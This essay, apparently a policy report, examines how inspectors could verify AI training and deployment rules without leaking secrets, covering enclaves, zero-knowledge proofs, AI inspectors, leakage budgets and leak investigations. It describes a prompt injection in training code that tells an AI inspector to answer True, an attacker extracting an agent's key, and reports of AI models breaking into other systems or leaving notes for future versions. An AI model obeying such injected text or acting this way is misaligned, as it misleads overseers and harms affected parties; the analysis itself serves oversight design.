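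Enclaves are more convincing when a company and a regulator share a legal system and mostly want protection from careless or curious staff. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them to process customers' private data, and Nvidia's H100 chip has a mode that extends the protection to AI calculations. Leading AI companies have been slower to offer them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a confidential service of this kind. It estimates that companies could adapt existing equipment for inference within two or three years if a regulator required it, but gives no estimate for large training runs.

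### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted hardware. It shows mathematically that the host performed a certain calculation correctly on its secret data, without revealing the data to the inspector. The host generates the proof on its own computers, so no foreign machine or program touches the records.

The disadvantage is that generating the proofs takes a lot of computing time. Cankaya's overview gives figures for two systems that prove a single pass through a finished model. ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million weights. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. The same chip could run the pass itself in less than a second.

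Proofs of training are further behind, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them on much smaller models. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. If proving a training step takes three times as long as proving a pass over the same text, then at zkLLM's speed a single A100 would need about 54 days to prove one step on four million tokens, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

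Sampling makes the computation required for such proofs more manageable. For models in use, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could generate proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule. An inspector could sample training steps in the same way, but each proof would be far larger.

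The standard zero-knowledge proof systems also make a model's architecture public, because it determines the form of the proof. They conceal the weights, but the architecture is one of the secrets that hosts guard most closely. Anthropic withholds its architectures even from METR, so it would be unlikely to publish them for a treaty. Some researchers have hidden the architecture too, but only for a type of network used mainly to recognise images. The proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so a proof may not reproduce exactly what the chips did.

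### AI models as inspectors

All these methods repeat a calculation or measure a quantity. Other questions require reading the host's files, such as whether a filter runs on all the training data or is switched off for one source. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) assigns the reading to an AI model, which runs inside an enclave, examines the host's private files with software tools and answers the inspector's question. Cankaya's overview lists the four permitted answers as True, False, Unsure and Error. The host keeps a private log of every exchange between the systems involved and shows it only if strictly necessary.

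The host could try to deceive an AI inspector by hiding a sentence in a file. For example, a comment in the training code might tell the model that an authority has already approved the file and that the correct answer is True. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and *Agentic Witnessing* names it as a threat. A human inspector who read the file would probably recognise the trick and treat it as evidence of cheating, but if an AI inspector read it for her, she would receive only the word True.

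An AI inspector can also misjudge a record without being deceived, as the Hugging Face investigators saw with their own AI agents. Commenters on Cankaya's overview warned that inspectors would learn to ignore a system that often raised false alarms, so a host could cheat on a scale small enough to pass for another error. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, but the host may then also have more capable models to help it hide violations.

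| Technique | Published results | Main obstacle in an audit of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests | Up to 1 billion weights, for 1.3% of the training computation | Small additions of data, reinforcement learning |
| Enclaves | Commercial use for private data, with small blocks for fine-tuning | Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | 13 billion weights, 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | They don't cover training and usually reveal the architecture |
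| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | 10 million weights, about 15 minutes a step | Cost |
| AI inspectors | Early prototypes | Deception and false alarms |
| Current sensors | At least 99.9% of forbidden training flagged in 23.4 hours of recordings | They can't show what a permitted run trained on |

### Vetting the checking program

Unless the host uses zero-knowledge proofs, it has to let a program written by outsiders read its most valuable files, so it will want to read the program first and should check it for tests that reveal more than the rule requires. For example, a program presented as a compliance check could output "failed" whenever the learning rate is above 0.001, which would disclose something about the learning rate.

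Reading the program's source code isn't enough, because computers run a compiled version that people can't easily read. Both sides should compile the program separately from the same source and confirm that the results have the same fingerprint. Gloria Z points out that most software doesn't yet compile identically every time, so the program's developers have to design for this from the start. If the fingerprints match, both sides sign the program, and the cluster runs only programs with both signatures. The host can also test the program on invented records before supplying the real ones.

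The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour, because a setting outside it can change what an approved program does while the signature still looks valid. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this problem when it audited WhatsApp's enclave system.

A host that vets the tests may learn how to defeat them. Shavit proposes that inspectors build up secret collections of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods secret. But a host is unlikely to let secret programs read its confidential files. *Agentic Witnessing* instead publishes the auditing system's full source code for all parties to examine.

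As a compromise, the inspectorate could show the host the tests only after the host has handed over commitments to its records. By then the host can no longer change those records to suit the tests. It would know the tests by the next run, so the inspectorate would have to keep writing new ones. This weakens the audit less than publishing the tests in full beforehand, and the host can still refuse a program that would reveal too much.

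The inspector also has reason to distrust the host's code. To repeat a segment of training, the cluster has to run the host's own training program, which might skip the training and copy the expected result from a file disguised as data. Withholding the second checkpoint from the machine that repeats the training doesn't help if the host has hidden a copy elsewhere. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a partial repeat as an unsolved problem. If detection requires people to read the training code, they will learn the know-how that the automated check was supposed to hide.

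AI inspectors are the hardest to vet. Publishing the software around the model doesn't help much, because nobody can predict a model's judgements from its weights. Whoever supplied the model could have trained it to overlook certain violations. Each side could bring its own model and accept a verdict only when both models agree, though this would lead to more disputes.

### The objection that short secrets will still leak

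Critics of these designs objected in 2026 that if the inspector supplies the machine that repeats the host's work, the host can't be sure the machine has no hidden way to send information out, such as faint radio signals or changes in power use. Physical isolation can make such a channel very slow, which protects the weights. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each would take about 250 years to leak. But the forty training settings in an earlier example amount to only 240 bits, which would leak in a quarter of a second.

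According to Cankaya's overview, keeping hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That limit is good enough for the host's ordinary servers, where the concern is that the host might smuggle out the results of forbidden work. The overview says that even a few bits could matter for the checking computers, which handle the host's secrets. But it says these computers might fill only three server racks, so the host can guard them far more strictly than a whole data centre.

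Another approach is to change who controls the machine. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, describes three arrangements. The inspector's computer can work inside an enclosure that the host controls, the host's computer can work inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the host can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The second arrangement keeps the host's secrets off the inspector's machine, but the inspector then depends on a computer that the host built, and may be able to verify only what she can measure from outside, such as how much data went in and came out. Those measurements might show that no large training run took place, but not what a permitted run trained on.

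Some supporters of verification reply instead that a strict agreement might require the parties to be open about their algorithms anyway. This would settle the objection by giving up the secrets, and the companies' behaviour towards evaluators in 2026 suggests they would resist it.

A checking computer can leak secrets, but that doesn't make human inspectors safer. To leak a setting through the computer, someone has to build a hidden transmitter, get it past the host's guards and place a receiver nearby, while an inspector who reads the setting only has to remember it. A host that fears a rival intelligence service should still prefer the computer, provided it can inspect and guard the equipment itself.

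### Rules that no program can test

Cankaya's overview distinguishes checking whether a model is on an approved list from deciding whether a new model belongs there. A program can check the list exactly by comparing fingerprints. Deciding whether to add a new model requires judgement, as does deciding whether a model's answers are evidence of a forbidden use.

A program can check only part of what many safety rules are meant to ensure. It can confirm that a developer ran a required test and that the model scored below the limit, but not that the developer made a serious effort to bring out the dangerous behaviour. If a rule requires models to reason in words that people can monitor, a program can confirm that the words exist, but not that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

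To help check Apollo Research's claim about training incentives, a program could report whether attempts at subversion scored above average, but a person would have to find out why. No one would have written a test in advance for the notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for future versions of itself.

Governments may try to avoid these problems by choosing rules that a program can test. A limit on computation is attractive partly because it is a single number. But Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't establish that the rule achieves its purpose, and a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may still be dangerous.

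Harack and colleagues discuss data centres that both sides have verified, and consider whether such checks need humans at all. For a rule with an exact test, people may be needed only to guard the equipment and investigate failures. For other rules, a program can reduce how much people have to read. It could search a million recorded attempts for signs of subversion and pass the 50 most suspicious to two assessors, who would read them inside the secure facility. The assessors would still learn something about the host's reinforcement learning, but they wouldn't need to see the architecture, the data mixture or the log of failed experiments.

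## Counting what repeated pass-or-fail answers reveal

Even a program that reports only "passed" or "failed" gives the inspector some information about the records it reads. Shavit claims that a host whose run passes in the trusted cluster discloses no sensitive information, including its hyperparameters. This is nearly true when the inspector gets only one verdict, on a publicly known limit. But the same proposal lets the inspector compute any function of the records that helps determine whether the host kept the rules, and a series of well-chosen functions can recover a secret one answer at a time.

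Better cryptography doesn't remove this leak. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that even a zero-knowledge proof reveals whatever follows from the claim it proves. If a host proves in zero knowledge that its learning rate is below 0.001, the inspector still learns that upper bound.

### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a secret. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) describes entropy as the minimum number of yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to recover the secret. A setting with 64 equally likely values has an entropy of six bits, because six questions that each halve the remaining values are enough to identify the right one.

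An answer that the inspector could have predicted carries less than one bit. If a host passes a check with probability p, the answer carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If hosts pass a check 95% of the time, each answer reveals about 0.29 bits on average. A pass reveals only −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, while a failure reveals −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits. This imbalance is not a defect, because inspectors run the check to find failures, but a host that plans for the average will underestimate how much a failure reveals.

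Even when some answers are surprising, k yes-or-no answers carry at most k bits on average, because they have only 2^k possible outcomes and so can't sort the host's possible secrets into more than 2^k groups. This limit holds even when each question depends on the earlier answers. Twelve answers have 4,096 possible outcomes, far too few to identify a complete 240-bit configuration. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same counting argument to study how analysts can safely reuse test data.

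### Finding a learning rate in seven questions

A single learning rate contains much less information. Suppose a rival knows that the rate lies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² and treats two rates less than 10% apart as the same. The range covers a factor of 1,000, so it contains ln 1,000 / ln 1.1, or about 72, distinguishable values. Seven pass-or-fail answers could be enough to identify the rate, because they can separate 128 values, while six can separate only 64.

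The inspector chooses each threshold so that it splits the remaining range into two equal ratios. If the true rate is 0.00058, her search goes like this:

| Question | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate above 0.00032? | Yes | 0.00032 to 0.01 |
| Above 0.0018? | No | 0.00032 to 0.0018 |
| Above 0.00075? | No | 0.00032 to 0.00075 |
| Above 0.00049? | Yes | 0.00049 to 0.00075 |
| Above 0.00060? | No | 0.00049 to 0.00060 |
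| Above 0.00054? | Yes | 0.00054 to 0.00060 |
| Above 0.00057? | Yes | 0.00057 to 0.00060 |

Each of these questions could pass for a compliance check on a hyperparameter. An inspector allowed to choose 20 such questions a month could learn all 40 settings in about a year.

The inspector learns much less if she has to fix all seven thresholds before hearing any answer. They divide the range into eight intervals, so the answers carry at most three bits and give her the rate only to within a factor of about 2.4. But if she can word the questions freely, she could still identify the value exactly by numbering the 72 values in binary and fixing seven questions in advance, each asking whether a particular digit is a 1. The thresholds therefore have to come from the agreement. A rule that limits a run to 10²⁶ operations needs one threshold, and the inspector has no reason to ask about any other.

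### When a verdict on one fact reveals another

Even an agreed threshold can expose a secret related to the rule. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues simulated a nuclear inspection in which a genuine item contained caesium and one of two other isotopes, and the host wanted to hide which one. A detector counted gamma rays in one energy band, and the inspector saw only "Valid" or "Invalid".

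The two isotopes produced about 1,510 and 1,450 counts a second, and fake items gave different counts. With a fairly wide range of acceptable counts, the verdict could leak nearly 0.8 of the one bit needed to identify the isotope. A narrower range leaked very little and still gave reasonable evidence that the item was genuine.

The figure of 0.8 is a worst case. The host can't know what the inspector already believes, so Reinhardt and colleagues searched for the prior beliefs that would let her learn the most. An AI host should do the same. Suppose a rival has heard that the host was choosing between two designs, one needing 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the other 1.2 × 10²⁶. A verdict on whether the run stayed under a limit of 10²⁶ would then reveal which design the host chose. Reinhardt and colleagues conclude that a verdict reveals nothing about a secret only if the two are statistically independent,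 and few facts about a training run are independent of the rest.

### Setting a leakage budget

A leakage budget is an agreed upper limit on the information an audit may release, counted in bits. The simplest way to set one is to agree on a closed list of questions. If the list contains twelve yes-or-no questions and the program answers each once, the verdicts can release at most twelve bits. If hosts pass each question 95% of the time, independently of the others, the expected total is 3.4 bits, and a host that passes all twelve releases 0.9 bits. A closed list rules out follow-up questions, but the two sides could reserve a few bits for them, provided the host sees each question before the program answers it.

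A cap on answers needn't limit the number of tests. *SciCheck* (2026) gives a formula for spot checks that repeat random segments of a run. If the host fabricated a share s of the segments and every fabricated segment fails its test, the chance that k tests all pass is at most (1 − s)^k. The inspector would need 29 tests to catch 95% of runs with a tenth of the segments fabricated. The program can run all 29 inside the trusted cluster and release one combined verdict, which reveals at most one bit instead of 29. If the verdict is a fail, the inspector doesn't know which segment failed until an investigation begins.

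In the *SciCheck* experiments on a small image model, ten tests missed the fraud in 22 of 45 runs (49%) when a tenth of the segments were fabricated. The formula predicts at most 35%. In 21 of the 22 runs, the tested segments by chance included no fabricated ones. In the remaining run, a partly fabricated segment fell within the allowed tolerance, which the formula does not account for.

Repeat tests must also count against the budget. A host that fails by accident will want a second try, and so will an inspector who suspects a false pass. In checks on finished models, the exact reproduction shown by Cankaya removes one reason for repeats, because a host that has recorded how many requests the chips processed together can't blame a mismatch on rounding. Another approach is to allow tests only on fixed dates. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) suggests testing models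 once a year on a pre-announced day. This schedule is meant to stop developers from learning a secret test, but in an audit it would restrict leaks in both directions. It would also leave violations undetected for up to a year.

The budget must cover everyone who might share answers. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) certifies a limit on what customers of a document-search service can learn jointly if they secretly pool their results. If five governments each had a different list of twelve questions, together they could collect up to 60 bits about the same host.

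### Clocks, error messages and other extras

All these counts assume that only the verdict leaves the cluster. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a safety audit that runs on encrypted data but still exposes the timing of requests and the layout of the data. If a check can finish at any second within an hour, its finishing time alone could carry log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8 bits, almost as much as all twelve answers together.

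The remedy is to make the timing uniform. In some runs, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) padded the time for each proof to a fixed window and processed items in random order. A trusted cluster could release every verdict at noon on an agreed day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway device that would erase timing signals, and messages hidden in network headers, from all traffic leaving a data centre.

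An error message such as "file 212 is missing" can reveal how the host organises its data. Even a program that can only answer True, False, Unsure or Error releases up to two bits each time, so twelve answers could carry 24 bits. The program could give the same message for an error as for a failed check, but then an honest host with a broken disk would face an investigation.

The host may reveal far more before the verdict. In Shavit's procedure, reporting how far the weights moved between checkpoints could take 10,000 bits, at about ten bits for each of 1,000 segments. The distances would probably also reveal the learning-rate schedule, because weights tend to move less when the rate falls. Shavit notes that the host could prove these distances with a zero-knowledge proof, but the proof would confirm them without hiding them. It would be safer for the program to read the distances inside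 the cluster and select the suspicious segments itself.

Some verdicts also depend on an outside expert's judgement, such as whether a set of biology papers is dangerous. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for every claim that relies on outside judgements or experiments. Their example is a drug company that wants to prove a secret molecule works. The buyer can't test the molecule without a sample, and a sample would reveal its structure. A proof becomes possible if the expert signs each answer, but she has to see what she is judging, so the host has to worry about what she remembers.

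### A budget that only failures use up

Dwork and colleagues offer a more flexible budget. Their program, Thresholdout, confirms an analyst's result when it roughly agrees with hidden test data. Each disagreement reduces the budget by one, and the program stops answering when the budget reaches zero. Confirmations don't reduce it, so the analyst can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them produce a disagreement.

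An audit could allow up to 100 pass-or-fail questions and stop at the second failure. There is one possible outcome with no failures, 100 with one and 4,950 with two, for a total of 5,051. The answers therefore carry at most 12.3 bits, compared with up to 100 bits if the audit didn't stop early.

A budget for failures wouldn't protect a learning rate from an inspector who can choose her thresholds. She could start at the top of the range and ask whether the rate is below each of the 72 values in turn. She would get passes until a single failure revealed the rate. A host that accepts such a budget still needs agreed thresholds and a cap on the total number of questions.

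### What noise costs in missed violations

A host may propose that the program sometimes give a wrong answer on purpose. This slows down a search but doesn't stop it. If the program flips each answer with probability p, *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the average number of questions for a large search among n values as about log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of one flip. Applied to the 72 learning rates, the formula gives these rough figures:

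| Answers flipped | Questions that find the learning rate | Violations that pass one check | Honest hosts that fail at least one of 12 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | None | None |
| 10% | about 12 | 10% | 72% |
| 25% | about 33 | 25% | 97% |
| 40% | about 210 | 40% | 99.8% |

At 10% noise, a spying inspector needs five more questions, and one violation in ten gets through. She can also reduce the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer, a method that *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses. Asking five times cuts a 10% error rate to about 0.9%. To prevent this, the program would have to store its first answer and return it every time.

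If noise only turned passes into failures, the audit would miss no violations, but the noise would hide less from inspectors. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) relates the number of questions in a noisy binary search to the capacity of the noisy channel. By that measure, a 10% false-alarm rate would raise the number only from seven to about eight.

Thresholdout's noise is less damaging because it shifts the threshold slightly, so an answer is likely to be wrong only when the true value is close to the limit. If the noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, as in Thresholdout, and averages 2% of the limit in either direction, a run 2% over the limit would pass about 18% of the time and a run 10% over would pass 0.3% of the time. The host gains little from this noise under a fixed list, because the inspector can't move the threshold to search for the exact total.

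Thresholdout takes its method of adding noise from differential privacy, a theory for publishing facts about a dataset without exposing any single entry. A differentially private method guarantees that adding or removing one entry changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The values of ε add up over successive questions, so it is natural to set a budget for their total.

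Differential privacy is a poor fit for many audits because it hides the presence of any single document, which the inspector may need to detect, but can leave the host's data recipe exposed. Suppose a search for a forbidden virus sequence is differentially private with ε = 1 and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean datasets. If the host adds one document containing the sequence, the chance of an alarm can rise to at most 2.7%, so the search misses the violation at least 97% of the time. Yet a differentially private program could publish the share of computer code in a dataset of a billion documents almost exactly, because one document barely changes that share.

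Delaying a verdict makes the bits it reveals less valuable but doesn't reduce their number. Over a six-month delay, a secret would lose a little under half its value, as with a cooling-off period, but a host that had broken the rules could complete two more 90-day runs. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar trade-off in military codes in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, warning that if an officer needed a whole day to decipher a battle plan, the delay might do more harm than a leak. Holding every verdict for a day or two is a better compromise, since it hides the finishing times and barely delays enforcement.

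### One bit can be worth more than hundreds

The number of bits revealed limits what a rival can gain. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites the "miracle" theorem, which covers any way of measuring the gain from a guess, provided that a rival never loses by acting on a wrong one. It implies that k yes-or-no answers can multiply a rival's expected gain by at most 2^k. One answer can therefore at most double the expected gain, but doubling matters far more when the gain was already large.

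An AI developer can lose valuable know-how through a single pass-or-fail answer. Suppose a rival thinks a training method has a 10% chance of working at scale. Trying it costs $50 million, and if it works it saves $200 million. The rival would lose $30 million on average by trying it, so it doesn't. If it learns that the method works, it can use the method and gain $150 million after costs. The chance of that is 10%, so the answer has an expected value of $15 million to the rival, although it carries less than half a bit of information on average. By contrast, the random number that a host attaches to a record before fingerprinting it might be 256 bits long and worth nothing to anyone else.

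Wiener objected to treating information as a commodity partly because its pieces don't add up like money and its value depends on what people already know. Alvim (2018) similarly notes that some measures assume an adversary must guess a whole secret in one try, though many adversaries profit from learning a part or property of it. For example, a rival who learns that a method works at scale can use that fact without knowing any of the host's settings.

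The host should therefore estimate the value of each possible answer as well as count its bits. A question such as "Did the run use method X?" needs extra care, because a failure would show rivals that the host thought the method worth using. The program could combine that question with the other eleven in a single verdict, so that a failure wouldn't reveal which rule the host had broken. The inspector would still know that something was wrong, but only the investigators would have to learn that the cause was method X.

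## Detecting a leak and responding to it

Suppose a host shows inspectors a training run that uses an unusual method, and six months later a rival announces a model built with the same method. The host will suspect the inspectors but may have no evidence beyond the rival's success. The rival can say that its own researchers found the method, that it hired someone who knew it, or that a published paper suggested it.

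Any of these explanations could be true, and some would be a complete defence in court. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a company to use a secret that it discovered independently or worked out from a product. The host would therefore have to show that the knowledge passed from an inspector to the rival.

### What a rival's timing can show

If the half-life of a secret is 7.4 months, as in the earlier estimate, a rival has a 43% chance of finding the method by itself within six months. Suppose that inspectors leak in 1% of audits, and that a rival who receives a leak has a 90% chance of using it within six months. When the rival announces the method in July, the probability that an inspector leaked it is

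0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.43) ≈ 2%.

The announcement doubles the probability of a leak, but an accusation would still be wrong 98 times in 100. If the host had good reason to put the risk at 30% beforehand, because the inspector answered to a rival government, the announcement would raise it to 47%. The announcement's timing therefore adds little to what the host already believed about the inspector.

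A close match in some arbitrary detail is better evidence of a leak. If only one independent developer in a hundred would have made the same odd choice, a match raises the 1% suspicion to 48%. But the host can rarely see such details in a rival's finished product.

### Access logs and lists of readers

An access log records which files each inspector opened and when. It can help clear an inspector who never opened the relevant file, or show that another opened files her task didn't require. The log doesn't show whether an inspector remembered what she read or told anyone about it.

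Logs also help detect a leak only if someone examines the right part of them. According to the US indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, he began in May 2022 to copy confidential material about the company's AI computing systems into a notes program, convert the notes to PDF files and upload them to a personal account. Google found the uploads more than a year later, when it reviewed its network records after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. If an inspector memorized the same material, there would be no uploads to find.

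Gaps in the records can mislead investigators too. In summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions to see whether its models had broken into other companies' systems, and found three incidents. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company later discovered that it had missed a set of sessions, which led it to a fourth incident.

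A list of everyone who knew the secret helps narrow the search, provided it includes the host's own staff. In the earlier example, 20 employees who knew a method left for competitors each year. Two inspectors with a 1% chance each of leaking it would add 0.02 expected leaks, so former employees are a much more likely source. This reasoning fails if the rival hires almost nobody from the host, but even then the source could be a hacker or a current employee rather than an inspector.

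### Marked values and the harm they can do

The host can also give each inspector a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy shows whose version it came from. Four details with two variants each produce 16 versions, enough for twelve inspectors. But an unrelated document would have a one-in-16 chance of matching any particular version, so the host would want about 20 details, which reduce that chance to one in a million.

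A planted false value can show that information moved without showing that anyone broke a rule. Publishers have long planted false entries to detect copying. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put invented listings in its directory, and four of them turned up in a competitor's. This helped show copying, but the telephone company lost because American copyright law doesn't protect bare facts. In December 2010, Google planted false results for about 100 meaningless search terms, and between seven and nine of them later appeared on Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft replied that it had learned from the clicks of users who had agreed to share them.

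Marks that distinguish each inspector's version of a document work best when someone copies the text word for word. An inspector who remembers a learning rate of 0.000583 as "about 0.0006" has unintentionally removed the mark. An invented project name is more likely to survive, because people repeat names in conversation. If only one inspector's version mentions "Project Heron" and a journalist asks the host about it, the host knows which version leaked, but not whether the inspector leaked it, since someone may have stolen her notes.

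False values can also ruin the audit. If the host alters the learning rate, rerunning a segment of training won't reproduce the next checkpoint, and the inspector will reasonably suspect cheating. Any altered file will fail to match the fingerprint the host handed over earlier. Worse, a host caught with a false token count could claim it had planted the figure to catch leaks.

To avoid this, the host should mark only wording, layout and invented names, never figures or code. It should also give a sealed list of the marks to an inspectorate official outside the audit team. If an inspector finds a contradiction, the official can check whether the host declared it in advance. The unmarked originals must still go to the trusted cluster for the fingerprint checks. With these limits, the marks mostly catch careless copying, but the evidence stays sound.

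### How the chemical inspectorate handles an alleged breach

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the director-general of the OPCW must promptly open an investigation if he sees sufficient indication of a breach of confidentiality, or if a member state alleges one. He must discipline staff who broke the rules, and for serious breaches he may waive their immunity so that a national court can hear the case. Member states must help the investigation as far as they can. A special commission on confidentiality disputes considers breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW.

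The organisation is not liable for its staff's breaches. A company that lost a trade secret would therefore have to sue the inspector, who probably couldn't pay for the loss, and it could sue only if the director-general had waived the inspector's immunity. An accusation alone doesn't stop an audit, because the breach procedure gives the accusing state no right to suspend inspections during the investigation.

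The director-general must report to the member states every year on how the organisation protects confidential information. There appears to be no public record of the disputes commission deciding a case. In the Douma case, an internal document became public in May 2019, and the findings against the two former inspectors came about nine months later. An AI secret with a half-life of 7.4 months would lose more than half its value in that time. The investigators also had a leaked document to start from, which they would not have if an inspector had passed on a method by phone.

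### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge an alleged leak, even when the company can question its own employees. On 1 October 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people, later named as safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

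The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The investigation followed The Information's September story about a new technique in Astra. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt had helped METR examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that work.

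OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear. A week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Each of them disputes the company's account. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening one sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

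All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for their safety work. OpenAI denies this and says it found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (statement reproduced in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Associated Press (2026) notes that the company gave no further details.

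The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak on their own. Someone leaking secrets would have a reason to use them, but Korbak says they are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this use, and that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. A company can reasonably punish staff for using unapproved channels, but the punishment doesn't establish that anyone leaked a secret.

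The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, whether any of it reached The Information, or whether a competitor gained anything. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz says most outside commentators believed the researchers, though he accepts that OpenAI may have legal and practical reasons for silence. In 2024, OpenAI also fired two other researchers for alleged leaking, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

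An inspectorate could avoid some of this uncertainty by letting a few independent people see the evidence in confidence. Those people could then announce whether the host had shown that a particular secret reached an unauthorised person, without naming the secret.

### Leaks through the evaluator's own computers

A secret can leak even when an evaluator's staff are honest. In an August notice, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at its own organisation. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either, but considers both near misses.

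In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written software silently switched off its login check and exposed the server to the internet. An attacker got the digital key that one of the agents used to access AI models by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of free computing credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so much computation and the free credits had no spending limit.

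METR's practice of separating sensitive work from the rest limited the damage, because the key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive data. But the attacker drew attention by running up an enormous bill, whereas someone who copied a page about a model's architecture would cause no comparable jump in usage.

The separation failed in May. METR had accidentally put some sensitive model output in a database meant for less sensitive results, and a flaw in a public website made the database accessible in principle. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. Hackers were probing METR's systems at the time, including the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

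METR classes information about architectures and training processes as "highly sensitive", its top category. Based on investigations by METR and a security firm it hired, METR believes that none of this information was exposed. It has since hired a security lead, expanded its logging and moved its public websites to a separate system.

Break-ins like these make it harder to blame a leak on a particular inspector, because a rival could have stolen her notes. Hackers can steal less from evaluators who work on the host's own computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The inspectorate should still have to report any break-in to the hosts quickly, even if it seems harmless. METR told the company whose key the attacker had stolen, and kept it informed.

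### Remedies that can damage the audit

Excluding a suspected inspector is quick and protects whatever she hasn't yet read. But it doesn't stop her from leaking what she already knows, and a host could use accusations to remove inspectors who ask awkward questions. If hosts excluded inspectors on the 2% suspicion calculated above, nearly all of those excluded would be innocent. A treaty could let the host stop an inspector's access at once but require a replacement within days. Accusations that an investigation doesn't support could count towards the number of inspectors the host is allowed to refuse.

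Damages are meant to compensate the host and deter leaks. Under the American trade-secrets act, a court can award the owner's loss and add up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious theft. For the log worth $18.5 million, the maximum would be $55.5 million. Few evaluators could pay that, and the threat might make an honest one avoid files she ought to read. Insurance would be better suited to accidental leaks, because an insurer is unlikely to cover a deliberate one.

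Punishing the host's own staff can also frighten people the inspectors need to interview. After the dismissals, Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI for clear rules on such contact. An OpenAI policy forbids retaliation and protects employees' reports to government agencies, but METR is a private organisation, so an engineer may not know whether a conversation with its staff has the same protection. When Anthropic engaged METR to investigate its models' break-ins, it dealt with this more directly by permitting employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

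That permission should also cover honest mistakes. If an engineer mentions a forbidden subject, the inspector can record having heard it and agree not to repeat it, and the host can correct the engineer without firing her. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Its staff could rely on this more easily if the rules listed which mistakes it would forgive.

Suspending inspections protects secrets the inspectors haven't seen, but it also gives a host that has broken the rules a way to stop the audit. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. Six weeks later the company announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, so it did not withdraw completely. The assessors got less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September, but no public evidence shows whether the alleged leak was the reason.

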